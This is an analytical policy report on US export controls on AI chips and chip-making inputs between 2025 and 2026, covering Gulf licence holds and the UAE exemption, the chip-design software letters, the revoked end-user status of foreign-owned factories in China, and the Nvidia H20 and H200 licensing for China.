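Lim also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the talks took so long because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick insisted that the Gulf states make the investments they had already promised in the United States before they received approval for chips. The UAE alone had promised $1.4 trillion. The approvals came the day after Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman met Trump at the White House.

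Commerce said the approvals would preserve American dominance in AI, in line with the AI Action Plan that Trump had issued in July 2025, and followed from the partnership agreements with both countries. It did not mention investment in its statement.

These explanations are compatible, since an official can want American chips in the Gulf and still use the licence to speed up an investment. The evidence for the investment condition is one newspaper's account, and nobody has published a list of the investments Lutnick wanted or those the two countries had made by November. The timing gives the account some support, because an approval the day after a summit looks more like the end of a negotiation than of a technical review. The UAE also received its approval on the same day as Saudi Arabia, although the visitor was Saudi.

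It is unclear how far this was strictly a licence hold, because neither BIS nor the companies published the filing dates. Talks about security terms could also have paused the 90-day clock, so BIS may have formally stayed within its time limit for much of 2025.

### The exemption for the UAE in July 2026

The war with Iran improved the UAE's position. The Emirates carried out dozens of airstrikes on Iran in 2026 and helped keep oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz, according to the Hindustan Times article. Emirati officials had lobbied for chips since the Biden administration, and after the war began they took their case directly to the White House. They cited India, whose trade status improved after Washington made it a Major Defense Partner in 2016, a title the UAE received in September 2024.

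On 10 July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved the United Arab Emirates (UAE) into country group A:5, which includes America's closest partners (*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). It removed the country from D:4 and D:3, the latter being the group for chemical and biological weapons concerns. BIS cited the UAE's part in the war, its investment in the United States and its work on export controls.

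Countries in Country Group A:5 are normally exempt from the chip licence requirement. BIS made an exception for the UAE and kept the requirement for buyers there that are not on an approved list.

| Buyer | Licence for advanced AI chips after July 2026 | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Not needed | Does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors |
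| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Not needed | No expiry date |
| G42 and Core42 | Not needed | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice |
| MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment firm | Needed | BIS intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies in the UAE | Needed | May ask BIS to add them to the list |
| Humain and other Saudi buyers | Needed | No change |

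The exemption applies only if the final recipient and all end users are on the list. Approved companies must still follow the rules on forbidden uses and users, such as the requirement that covers Chinese-owned firms everywhere.

A company that wants to join the list applies to BIS, and the Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule does not mention the Defense Department, which reviews ordinary chip licences. This may make the new route faster, but it removes a formal check by the department most likely to raise security objections.

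BIS expected the rule to cut only about 50 licence applications a year, so the Gulf dispute involved few applications. It expected the rule to save $950 in paperwork costs. The Hindustan Times cites industry analysts who think the wider access to chips could be worth billions of dollars.

### The demand that G42 become an American company

G42's exemption lasts 270 days, until 6 April 2027. In the introduction to the rule, BIS explained that G42 and Core42 must become US companies by then or apply for approval again. But under the binding text, the exemption ends on that date unless BIS gives notice, so becoming US companies would apparently not be enough to keep it.

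Export control lawyers told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a clause and did not know how G42 could satisfy it. Incorporating in an American state might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake. It might also be able to place its most sensitive business under a separate, American-controlled board. People familiar with the discussions told the Wall Street Journal that Emirati officials had indicated that G42 would become mostly American-owned. G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it already had substantial ties to the United States and would comply with all requirements.

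EnterpriseAM gives three possible motives. Washington may want a way out if chips or computing power reach China, something to bargain with while it waits for the promised $1.4 trillion, or a stake in G42 like the one it took in Intel. The rule does not show which is correct, but all three depend on the expiry date. G42 received no chips while it waited for a licence, and Washington could take its time. G42 can now buy chips, but it has to satisfy Washington before April.

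American ownership would also hurt G42's business. G42 offers governments what it calls sovereign AI, computing power they can rent while keeping legal and political control over their data. But with a warrant, US law enforcement can obtain data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that becoming American "would fatally compromise the core pitch" of this product.

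### Business ties and the question of motive

The looser export rules for the UAE also drew accusations of a conflict of interest. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Sheikh Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Trump later reported $263 million in income from the sale, according to the Hindustan Times article. MGX, whose licence applications BIS promised to review favourably, used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the rule.

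At a House hearing, Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the arrangement looked as if it could be an illegal exchange of money for favours. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, replied that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or World Liberty's executives. The White House has denied any conflict of interest.

Saudi Arabia and the UAE received identical approvals in November 2025, and both had reportedly promised large investments. Eight months later only the UAE received an exemption, so the investment promises alone cannot explain it. The UAE differed from Saudi Arabia in its part in the war and in the World Liberty deal, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences. The war explains the timing better, because the Emiratis had bought their World Liberty stake 18 months before the exemption. No published evidence shows that the payment influenced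 the decision.

### The UAE in the rule of November 2026

The licence requirement that BIS kept in July for the most powerful chips had a weak legal basis. BIS divides 3A090 into an upper tier, 3A090.a, which contains the chips sought for large data centres, and a lower tier, 3A090.b. Akin's *BIS Upgrades the UAE from Country Group D to Country Group A* points out that BIS amended the regulations only for the lower tier. For the upper tier, BIS relied on the worldwide requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule. It had promised not to enforce that requirement for most of the world, and simply announced that it would keep enforcing it for the UAE.

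In November 2026 BIS finally removed the AI Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement. To keep control of sales to the UAE, it had to add a separate licence requirement for the country. According to Holland & Knight, the new requirement has an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. The exception appears to carry over the July list, so the change made little practical difference for most buyers in the UAE.

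The same rule requires a licence for chips bound for data centres anywhere that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The July exemption does not override restrictions of this kind, so the requirement still applies to G42. If G42 rented out more than 12 million TPP, about 750 H100s, to Chinese-owned customers at a data centre, its suppliers would need a licence to send more chips there. BIS previously had to address this concern through the conditions of individual licences.

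### What was delivered

There is no public figure for how many GB300s G42 or Humain has received. Each company may buy up to 35,000, and Commerce did not say when the chips would arrive. The 70,000 chips that some news reports described as a shipment are the sum of the two limits.

The best figures for the UAE come from Microsoft, which said in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there under licences from the Biden administration. The count is Microsoft's own and covers only its own data centres, but it shows that the 2024 review slowed exports without stopping all of them. The 60,400 A100-equivalents in its September 2025 licences are again the amount it may ship, not the amount delivered.

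Deliveries to the UAE may now become harder to trace, because sales to G42 and the eight American companies need no licence and so will not appear in BIS's licensing figures. Humain's purchases still require licences, but BIS does not routinely publish what exporters ship under each one.

### What the hold bought and what it cost

The security undertakings are the best-documented gain. Commerce confirmed publicly that both approvals depended on them, and BIS said it would monitor compliance. Outsiders cannot judge how strict the undertakings are because their terms are not public. BIS keeps an export control officer in the UAE and has praised the country's export controls, but it wrote that praise to justify its own rule. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative research organisation, told the Wall Street Journal that help against Iran did not prove that the UAE could keep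 a data centre secure.

It is also unclear how long the undertakings will matter. BIS normally enforces such terms through the licence, and since July G42 has been able to buy chips without one. The list of approved buyers sets no security or reporting conditions for G42's chips. If the undertakings of November 2025 cover only the chips approved at that time, most of the chips G42 owns could soon fall outside them.

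The evidence that the hold produced investment is weaker. The Gulf states had already made the promises when Lutnick reportedly insisted on them, so the hold could at most have made them pay sooner. The reports do not say how much they paid or whether they would have paid anyway. A change in G42's ownership would be a more tangible result, but the company had not announced one by early November 2026.

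The main harm was probably delay to data centres, though the size of the delay is unknown. It also affected American companies, because Microsoft, OpenAI and others with plans in the UAE needed licences too. The Hindustan Times article describes the licensing process as laborious and often delayed, but it does not name a data centre that opened late because of it. Power supply and construction can also delay such projects.

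There is less evidence that the hold drove Gulf buyers to other suppliers. Neither company is known to have replaced its planned Nvidia order with Chinese chips, although the Trump administration's case for selling chips abroad assumes that countries without American technology will build on someone else's. Huawei is the obvious alternative, but switching to it would have been risky because BIS warned in May 2025 that using certain Huawei Ascend chips could violate American export controls. G42 had given up Chinese hardware to gain access to American chips, and a large order from Huawei would have endangered that access.

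## Suspended permissions in 2025: chip-design software and Korean and Taiwanese factories in China

In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) withdrew permissions that companies were already using. In May it told three makers of chip-design software that they needed a licence to sell to China. In August it announced that Chinese factories owned by Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea would lose the status that let them receive American equipment without separate licences. TSMC of Taiwan said that its Chinese plant would lose the same status.

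### How BIS stops trade that it has already allowed

How BIS withdraws permission for a trade depends on why the trade was lawful. It can suspend a licence, remove a factory from the list of validated end-users, or require a licence for goods that previously needed none, through a published rule or an is-informed letter.

In spring 2025 the Commerce Department used several of these methods at once. According to Buchwald and Liu's *Trump administration orders some US companies to halt sales to China*, a spokesperson told CNN that the department was reviewing exports of strategic significance to China and had in some cases suspended licences or added requirements "while the review is pending". The measures affected design software, jet engine technology, chemicals and machinery. In Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Halting Many China-Related Exports With More to Come, Sources Say* (2025), a trade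 consultant said that several clients had lost the use of existing licences, including deemed export licences for foreign employees.

An is-informed letter normally has a narrow target. In November 2021, BIS sent one to Cadence, an American chip-design software company, about a single Chinese customer. According to a document published by the Department of Justice, BIS had determined that the customer might be a front for the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university. Seven months later, BIS added the customer to the Entity List, which extended the restriction to every supplier.

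The May 2025 letters named the whole of China as the risk. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Takes Aim at Chinese Semiconductor Industry With Novel Export Controls Approach* (2025) calls this a novel use of such letters, though it notes that BIS had sent Nvidia a similar one about its H20 chip in April. A letter binds only the company that receives it, so a smaller American supplier without one could lawfully keep selling. BIS did not publish the letters, and Chinese customers learned their terms from suppliers and the press.

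Ignoring such a letter is the same violation as breaking a published rule. Penalties for export violations can be large. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to pay about $141 million to settle an investigation into about $45 million of sales to Chinese customers between 2015 and 2021.

### What Chinese chip designers lost

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to lay out the billions of transistors on a modern chip, simulate the circuits and check that a factory can make the design. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens control more than 70% of the Chinese EDA market, according to a Xinhua figure in RTHK's *Chip design firm Synopsys forced to stop Chinese sales* (2025). Caixin Global (2025) valued that market at about $3.75 billion in 2024. Siemens is German, but BIS sent its letter to an American subsidiary in Texas.

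The letters covered software and technology under two entries on the control list, 3D991 and 3E991. According to Cadence's regulatory filing, quoted by TipRanks, the company needed a licence whenever a party to the transaction was in China or was a Chinese military end user anywhere. Firms from allied countries had no exemption for their Chinese offices, so a European company's engineers in Shanghai lost access along with their Chinese competitors.

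| | Cadence | Siemens | Synopsys |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS letter | 23 May 2025 | 23 May 2025 | 29 May 2025 |
| Downloads in mainland China on 29 May | Blocked | Blocked for Calibre, its chip-checking software | Still open |
| Restriction lifted | 2 July | By 3 July | 2 July |
| Duration | 40 days | About 40 days | 34 days |

Software already installed on a customer's own computers kept working. But Kirkland & Ellis concluded that the letters barred updates, patches and other services, which a design team may need mid-project. Siemens confirmed in *A statement from Tony Hemmelgarn* (Hemmelgarn, 2025) that it had restricted access to everything under the two entries.

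Synopsys went further at first. It told its staff in China that it initially read the letter as a broad ban on products and services, according to *Synopsys halts China sales due to US export restrictions*. It stopped sales, deliveries and new orders, and closed its customer support portal to Chinese users. By mid-June it had reopened the portal with limited access and resumed sales of some hardware and ready-made circuit designs, according to TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly Resumes Limited Sales in China* (2025). Its main design tools stayed off sale. Part of the early stoppage was therefore probably a shipment halt, covering goods that BIS had not meant to restrict or was willing to let through.

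BIS would have had little time to decide any licence application before it withdrew the letters. If Cadence had applied on 23 May and BIS had registered the application that day, the 90-day limit would have run until 21 August, seven weeks after the withdrawal. BIS stopped the trade without refusing any applications or coming close to missing a deadline.

### A military risk that ended with a trade deal

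BIS said it sent the letters because it had determined that the shipments posed "an unacceptable risk" of military use in China. Officials and news reports connected the letters to China's controls on rare earth minerals, which manufacturers need for magnets, motors and electronics.

In mid-May the two governments had met in Geneva and cut their tariffs, the American rate from 145% to a minimum of 30% and the Chinese from 125% to 10%. China did not loosen its mineral controls, which irritated Washington. AIAA's *U.S. Suspends Exports of Jet Engine and Semiconductor Technology to China* (2025) quotes a New York Times report in which two people familiar with the matter said the suspension of sales was a response to those controls. After the negotiators met again in London in June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the United States would lift its "countermeasures", including those on chip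 software, once rare earths began to flow (Fortune, 2025). BIS rescinded the letters on 2 July, and Hemmelgarn announced the next day that Siemens had resumed sales and support.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denied on 11 June that there was any exchange of chips for rare earths, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals* (2025). His denial concerned controls on chips, so it is compatible with a trade involving chip-design software. Lutnick described such a trade two weeks later.

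The risk of military use probably did not fall between 23 May and 2 July, since the customers were the same and BIS announced no new safeguards. The simplest explanation is that the government needed a quick, easily reversed measure that hurt China, and the military-use provision gave it a legal basis. A defender of the letters could argue that the risk was real throughout but that access to the minerals mattered more. Even then, the government would have used the licence requirement as a bargaining tool and accepted a risk that BIS had just described as unacceptable.

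The software letters had some success as a bargaining tool. After the London talks, China agreed to speed up rare earth exports under its existing licensing system, according to KVIA. The United States had also restricted ethane and jet engines, so the agreement cannot be attributed to the software letters alone. China also kept the licensing system and announced new mineral controls within months. Washington responded in November by suspending the Affiliates Rule.

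### What it cost the software companies

The companies reported very different effects. Synopsys (2025) assumed that export controls would not change when it published its forecasts on 28 May. The next day it received its letter and withdrew the forecasts for the quarter and the year.

Cadence still took in $1.275 billion from April to June, 20% more than a year earlier and more than it had forecast. China's share of revenue fell from 11% to 9%. Two percentage points of that quarter's revenue come to about $25 million, but this is only a rough guide to the letter's effect because China's share also falls when other regions grow. Because the letter was still in force on 30 June, the company also had to remove some Chinese orders from its backlog. In the *Earnings call transcript* (2025) published by Investing.com, Cadence's chief financial officer, John Wall, said that strength elsewhere more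 than made up for China. Asked what China would have bought without the letter, he said it was very difficult to work out. By late July he expected Chinese revenue to grow slightly for the year, having earlier expected it to be flat.

Synopsys did worse that summer. Its revenue for the quarter to the end of July rose to $1.74 billion, helped by two weeks of sales from Ansys, an engineering-software company it had just bought. But revenue from its design IP business, which licenses ready-made circuit blocks to chip designers, fell 8% to $428 million. An analyst at Morgan Stanley put the shortfall against expectations at about $120 million. On the earnings call, chief executive Sassine Ghazi blamed the export restrictions, trouble at a large foundry customer, and the company's own choices about which products to develop.

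Ghazi argued that the restriction, which by his count lasted six weeks, did damage that continued after it ended. He said Chinese customers were now unsure whether to sign multi-year contracts, or whether they could finish a chip once they had started it. This is plausible because a chip takes years to design, and a customer that has lost its supplier's support mid-project has reason to look for another supplier, or at least to sign a smaller contract.

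However, a chief executive explaining a bad quarter has a motive to stress causes outside the company. Cadence received its letter earlier, and its design IP revenue grew by more than 25% in the quarter to June. Both companies' figures are worldwide, so they do not isolate China, but they suggest that Synopsys' foundry customer and product choices mattered a good deal. A year later, Synopsys (2026) reported that the business had returned to growth.

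The longer-term effect on Chinese buyers is less clear. Caixin Global reported that Huawei and several Chinese software firms had developed a tool for designing chips at 14 nanometres and above by March 2023. The letters gave other designers a reason to try such tools. Cadence's improved forecast for China suggests that few had switched by the end of July, perhaps because design teams cannot change software quickly.

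### The factories lose their status

The October 2022 limits on chip-making equipment for China also applied to the Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC plants there. The Commerce Department exempted Samsung and SK Hynix. In October 2023 it moved them to a more lasting arrangement by updating the list of goods their Chinese plants could receive as validated end-users (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023).

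On 29 August 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the end of this arrangement. *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) removed the entries for Samsung, SK Hynix and a Dalian plant that SK Hynix had bought but that was still listed under Intel's name. All three entries therefore covered Korean-owned factories. TSMC was not among them, but it announced that its Nanjing plant would lose validated end-user status on the same date as the others, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

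The rule appeared in the Federal Register on 2 September and took effect on 31 December, which gave the companies 120 days to apply for and receive licences. If BIS used all of its 90 days to review, a company had to have its application registered by 2 October to be sure of an answer in time. The autumn's government shutdown also fell within the 120 days.

BIS estimated that the change would add 1,000 licence applications a year and 495 hours of paperwork, at 29.7 minutes per form. The estimate leaves out the time factories spend waiting for parts, which is the larger burden if a production line has to stop.

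### Why these plants matter to AI servers

The Korean plants make memory chips. Samsung's factory in Xi'an and SK Hynix's in Dalian produce NAND, the flash memory in solid-state drives, and SK Hynix's factory in Wuxi makes DRAM, the working memory of computers. Industry estimates have put Xi'an at more than a third of Samsung's NAND output and Wuxi at around 40% of SK Hynix's DRAM output. SK Hynix supplies roughly a third of the world's DRAM, so Wuxi would account for more than a tenth of global supply.

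The link to AI is indirect. The companies make high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked next to an AI processor, in Korea. But an AI server also needs ordinary DRAM for its central processors and solid-state drives for its data. If Wuxi lost output, SK Hynix would probably try to make more ordinary DRAM in Korea, where it would compete with high-bandwidth memory for factory space. A shortage of spare parts in China could therefore raise the price of AI servers in America.

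TSMC's Nanjing plant matters less here because it makes no memory and uses older production methods to make logic chips. The most advanced AI processors come from TSMC's plants in Taiwan.

### Parity, upgrades and the allied reply

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave its reasons in a press release, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). It argued that a few foreign manufacturers had enjoyed a privilege that no American-owned factory in China had, and that the change would end this disadvantage for American companies. It said it intended to approve licences for the foreign manufacturers to run their existing plants, but not licences to expand capacity or upgrade technology.

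The equal-treatment argument is correct about the rules, but the practical benefit to American companies is harder to see. Intel had already sold its Dalian plant to a Korean competitor. American toolmakers sell some of the equipment that now needs licences, so they face the same delays and could lose orders to Japanese and European suppliers whose products fall outside American rules. The main American beneficiary would be Micron, which competes with both Korean companies in memory and does not make its memory wafers in China.

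The stronger argument for separate licences is that they let officials control upgrades. Officials can approve a spare pump and refuse a machine for the next generation of chips. Memory makers cut costs by moving to a new generation every few years, and each move requires new machines. Chinese workers gain advanced manufacturing skills from American equipment installed in factories in China, and the machines stay there if the owner sells the factory.

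However, BIS could have separated maintenance from upgrades without abolishing the status. It decided which goods each plant could receive, and it had revised the lists for Samsung and SK Hynix in 2023. A shorter list would have kept new machines out and let spare parts through without 1,000 applications. The distinction is also hard to apply case by case, because the replacement for a broken machine is often a newer model that makes better chips. BIS published no test for making it.

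South Korea's trade ministry replied that the stable operation of the plants in China mattered to the global supply chain, and that it would keep talking to Washington to limit the damage. South Korean companies had invested heavily in Xi'an and Wuxi before the 2022 controls, and the 2023 arrangement had encouraged them to expect continued access. Taiwan's economy ministry acknowledged that the change made operations at TSMC's Nanjing plant less predictable, but said the plant was a small part of the company's capacity. TSMC said it remained committed to keeping the plant running.

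### Licences for one year at a time

Washington compromised by granting annual licences. Reuters reported in late December 2025 that Samsung and SK Hynix had received them to bring chip-making equipment into their Chinese plants in 2026, and TSMC confirmed a similar licence for Nanjing at the start of January. The plants kept operating, and suppliers did not have to apply separately for every delivery.

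An annual licence is still weaker than the status it replaced. A validated end-user could order a part on its list whenever it needed one. Under the annual system, a company has to estimate its needs for the coming year and get them approved, which is difficult for a factory with thousands of parts that wear out at different rates. If its estimate is wrong, it may have to apply to BIS again mid-year.

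The permission also ends every December instead of running for the usual four years, so each year American officials can tighten the terms or ask Seoul and Taipei for something in return. There is no public evidence that they have asked for anything, but the software letters had shown that the Commerce Department would trade a licence requirement for concessions elsewhere. Each company with a 2026 licence needs a new approval for deliveries in 2027.

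## Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips for China: approved in public, held in review

BIS stopped Nvidia's sales to China a few weeks before it wrote to the chip-design software companies, which could sell there again after about 40 days. Nvidia heard twice in 2025 that it could sell to China again, in July about its H20 chip and in December about the more powerful H200. Both times it still had to wait for licences, for agreement on their terms, and for the Chinese government to let its customers buy. Nvidia had probably delivered only a small part of what BIS had approved when it stopped shipping the H200 to China in November 2026.

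### The H20: a letter, an assurance and a licence

Nvidia designed the H20 to fall just below the October 2023 limits. Its TPP is about 2,368, roughly 15% of the H100's. The lower tier of 3A090 starts at 2,400 for a chip of its density, so Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence. But TPP does not measure memory speed, and the H20 reads its memory faster than the H100 does, at about 4,000 gigabytes per second (GB/s) against 3,350. Memory speed matters for running a finished AI model because the chip must read the model's weights from memory again for each piece of text it produces.

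On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, to the other countries in group D:5, and to companies with a parent in those countries. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or the speed of its links to other chips. On 14 April the government said the requirement would last indefinitely. According to Nvidia's filing, officials were concerned that Chinese organisations might use the chips in a supercomputer.

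Nvidia had already made or ordered large numbers of H20s. It expected charges of up to $5.5 billion but recorded $4.5 billion for the quarter to 27 April 2025 because it could reuse some of the materials. It also missed about $2.5 billion of sales in that quarter and expected to lose another $8 billion in the next. AMD, its main American rival, expected charges of up to $800 million when its MI308 chip came under a similar requirement.

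In mid-July Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the government had assured it of licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to the talks on rare earths, about five weeks after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had denied any exchange of chips for minerals. Nvidia still could not ship the chips without the licences, and BIS issued the first ones around 8 August, two days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump.

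The wait lasted about three and a half weeks, well inside the 90-day limit. But the assurance had already settled the outcome, so only the terms were left to negotiate. Within days, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these chips in China. He said he had first asked for 20%.

The legal basis for the payment was doubtful. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 Act does not let BIS charge a fee for a licence application. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* suggests that Congress examine whether the government has the authority to take a share of licensed sales. It also reports that some former officials worried that Washington was trading national security decisions for revenue or trade concessions, which it had previously refused to do when Beijing asked. At the end of August, Nvidia told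 investors that the government had not published any regulation requiring the payment.

By then Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under the new licences, mostly because of the Chinese government's actions. On 31 July China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged security flaws in the chip, which Nvidia denied. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia's H20 sales were about $50 million in the quarter to October 2025, compared with $4.6 billion in the quarter when the April letter arrived.

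### An announcement that changed no rule

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced on social media that Nvidia could ship the H200 to approved customers in China. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, TSMC would make each chip, Nvidia would bring it to the United States for inspection, and the government would collect a 25% import duty before the chip went on to China. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and the coming Rubin generation remained off limits.

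Tom's Hardware attributes the decision to a new view among some officials in Washington that a complete ban was pushing Chinese companies towards Huawei and other domestic suppliers. Selling them an older American chip might slow that shift without giving up the American lead.

For 38 days after the announcement, the regulations still required reviewers to presume denial for H200 exports to China. If Nvidia had applied for a licence on 9 December, officials would have had to choose between following the regulations and following the President's post.

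During those weeks, opponents in Congress asked for the licensing files. Gregory Meeks and Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrats on the House and Senate committees that oversee BIS, wrote to Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, according to Meeks's office. They relied on a provision of the 2018 Act that requires the Commerce Department to give licensing information to the chairman or senior minority member of the responsible committee.

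### The rule of January 2026

BIS published the rule that opened case-by-case review to some chips for China and Macau on 13 January 2026, and it took effect two days later. A chip qualifies only if its TPP is below 21,000, its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s, and it was on sale in the United States when the rule was published. The last condition prevents a supplier from designing a new chip just under the limits, as Nvidia had done with the H20.

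| Chip | TPP (approximate) | Memory bandwidth | Policy for users in China from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,400 | 4,000 GB/s | Case-by-case |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Case-by-case |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Case-by-case |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 8,000 GB/s | Presumption of denial |

The MI325X is less than 1% below the TPP limit, so BIS probably chose the limit to admit it. The memory test addresses the weakness in TPP that the H20 exposed, but every chip in the table that it excludes also fails the TPP test.

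Meeting the limits is only the start. As the Bureau of Industry and Security sets out in the rule, an applicant must also certify several things and supply evidence for them:

- Exports to China will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity from chips for American users.
- Sales to China and Macau will stay within the cap of half of American sales, counted in total TPP from the product's first sale in the United States.
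- No military or weapons-related user will receive the chips or use them over the internet.
- The Chinese recipient screens its own customers and protects the site. If it rents out computing, the applicant must also list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other countries.
- An independent American laboratory will test a sample from every shipment in the United States before the chips leave.

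For a single model, comparing total TPP gives the same result as counting chips. If AMD had sold 200,000 MI325Xs to American customers by the day it applied, it could export at most 100,000 to China. A chip that sold badly in the United States therefore has a low export limit, even if the manufacturer has plenty in stock.

The favourable policy applies only to exports from the United States. Chips sent straight from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, so the H200s had to pass through America, where the government could collect its 25%. The text of the rule does not mention the payment, but Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* describes it as one of the rule's conditions. The Constitution bans taxes on exports, so by charging a duty on imports the government avoided some of the legal difficulty of the 15% share in August.

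The laboratory requirement gives BIS another way to stop trade. BIS may disqualify a testing laboratory at any time and for any reason, and exporters that use it then lose case-by-case review until they find another. If all exporters used the same laboratory, a single letter disqualifying it could amount to a licence pause.

The rule also did not relax controls on Chinese companies' sites abroad. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, could get case-by-case review of a request for H200s in China, but the same request for its data centre in Malaysia would have faced a presumption of denial. BIS did not explain this difference, which seems inconsistent with the concern about military use, since officials can inspect a site in Malaysia more easily than one in China.

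In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), Kessler defended the change, arguing that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The reception in Congress was hostile. At a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing that week, the Republican chairman, Brian Mast, warned that China would probably overtake the United States in AI if Nvidia could sell its chips there freely, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). The witnesses did not think China was about to take the lead, but they did expect wider access to American chips to help the Chinese military.

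### Commerce and State disagree

The rule left the decision on each application to BIS and the reviewing departments. In early February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Commerce had finished its analysis while the State Department was pressing for tighter restrictions, to make it harder for China to use the chips against American security interests. Chinese customers were holding back orders until they knew whether the US would grant licences and on what terms.

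State could appeal against a licence, but the final appeal goes to the President, who had announced that he wanted the sales. State therefore had more to gain by arguing over conditions than by opposing the licences. A dispute over conditions need not breach the 90-day limit if the applicant agrees to wait.

The two departments seem to have reached a compromise that month. Lutnick told a Senate hearing that they had worked out detailed licence terms together, which Nvidia would have to accept. When Nvidia reported its results in late February, it told investors that the US government had approved small amounts of H200s for Chinese customers. Nvidia had earned nothing from these approvals and did not know whether China would allow the chips in.

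The first licences came about 11 weeks after the President's announcement and six weeks after the rule. Others took longer. An Nvidia spokesperson told Eastland and Ford that review and licensing had taken more than half a year. If Nvidia was counting from December, BIS was still deciding some applications in June.

Neither department has published its position, so it is hard to say what State obtained. Nvidia described the approvals as subject to "strict conditions and limited volumes", and the licensing records partly show the volume limits.

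### What BIS had approved by 11 May

Export licence records are confidential, but the 2018 Act lets the responsible congressional committees publish them after determining that withholding them is contrary to the national interest. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used this power on 19 November 2026. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the release the most detailed disclosure in the Act's history.

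Companies applied to sell 3.4 million H200 and MI325X chips to Chinese buyers between December 2025 and 11 May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, about a quarter, according to records reported in the Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*. The remaining chips, more than 2.5 million, include those in sales that BIS refused and those it cut from orders.

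Most of the attention went to four buyers that the Pentagon has put on its list of companies with alleged ties to China's military:

| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | About 950,000 | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | June 2026 |

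ByteDance, which was not among the four, received about 150,000 chips, as many as Tencent. The ride-hailing company DiDi received nearly 100,000. These six buyers account for about 60% of the approved total.

The records appear to show a ceiling of 75,000 chips per buyer from each supplier. Alibaba was allowed 75,000 chips from Nvidia. ByteDance and Tencent were each allowed about 75,000 from Nvidia and about 75,000 from AMD, and DiDi was allowed 75,000 from AMD. Baidu and BYD asked for fewer and received all they requested. If so, Alibaba was refused more than 90% of the chips it requested because it had asked for so many, and officials need not have considered it riskier than Tencent.

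Even with the ceiling, BIS approved over 12 times as many chips for China as the Commerce Department had approved for G42 and Humain together in November 2025. The Gulf chips were newer, but if each is worth three H200s, the Chinese licences covered about four times as much computing power. The two Gulf countries, both US partners, had waited well over a year for the smaller amount.

### Why few licensed chips arrived

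None of the approved chips had reached China by 11 May, according to the records. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* cites a May Reuters report that about 10 companies had clearance to buy the H200 but none had received any. In July, Kessler told the House committee that shipments had begun but were very few. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reports that BIS was still adding buyers at that point.

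By then China was causing much of the delay. Soon after the December announcement, officials from China's planning commission and its industry ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent and asked how many H200s they wanted and what they would use them for. Tom's Hardware, citing The Information, reports that the regulators were considering import limits tied to purchases of Chinese chips. A company might have to show that it was also buying from Huawei or the AI chip designer Cambricon.

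Washington took about 11 weeks after the President's announcement to issue the first licences. China first allowed sales in the quarter from late April to late July 2026, according to Eastland and Ford. The earliest licences therefore went unused for at least two months while Beijing decided whether to allow sales.

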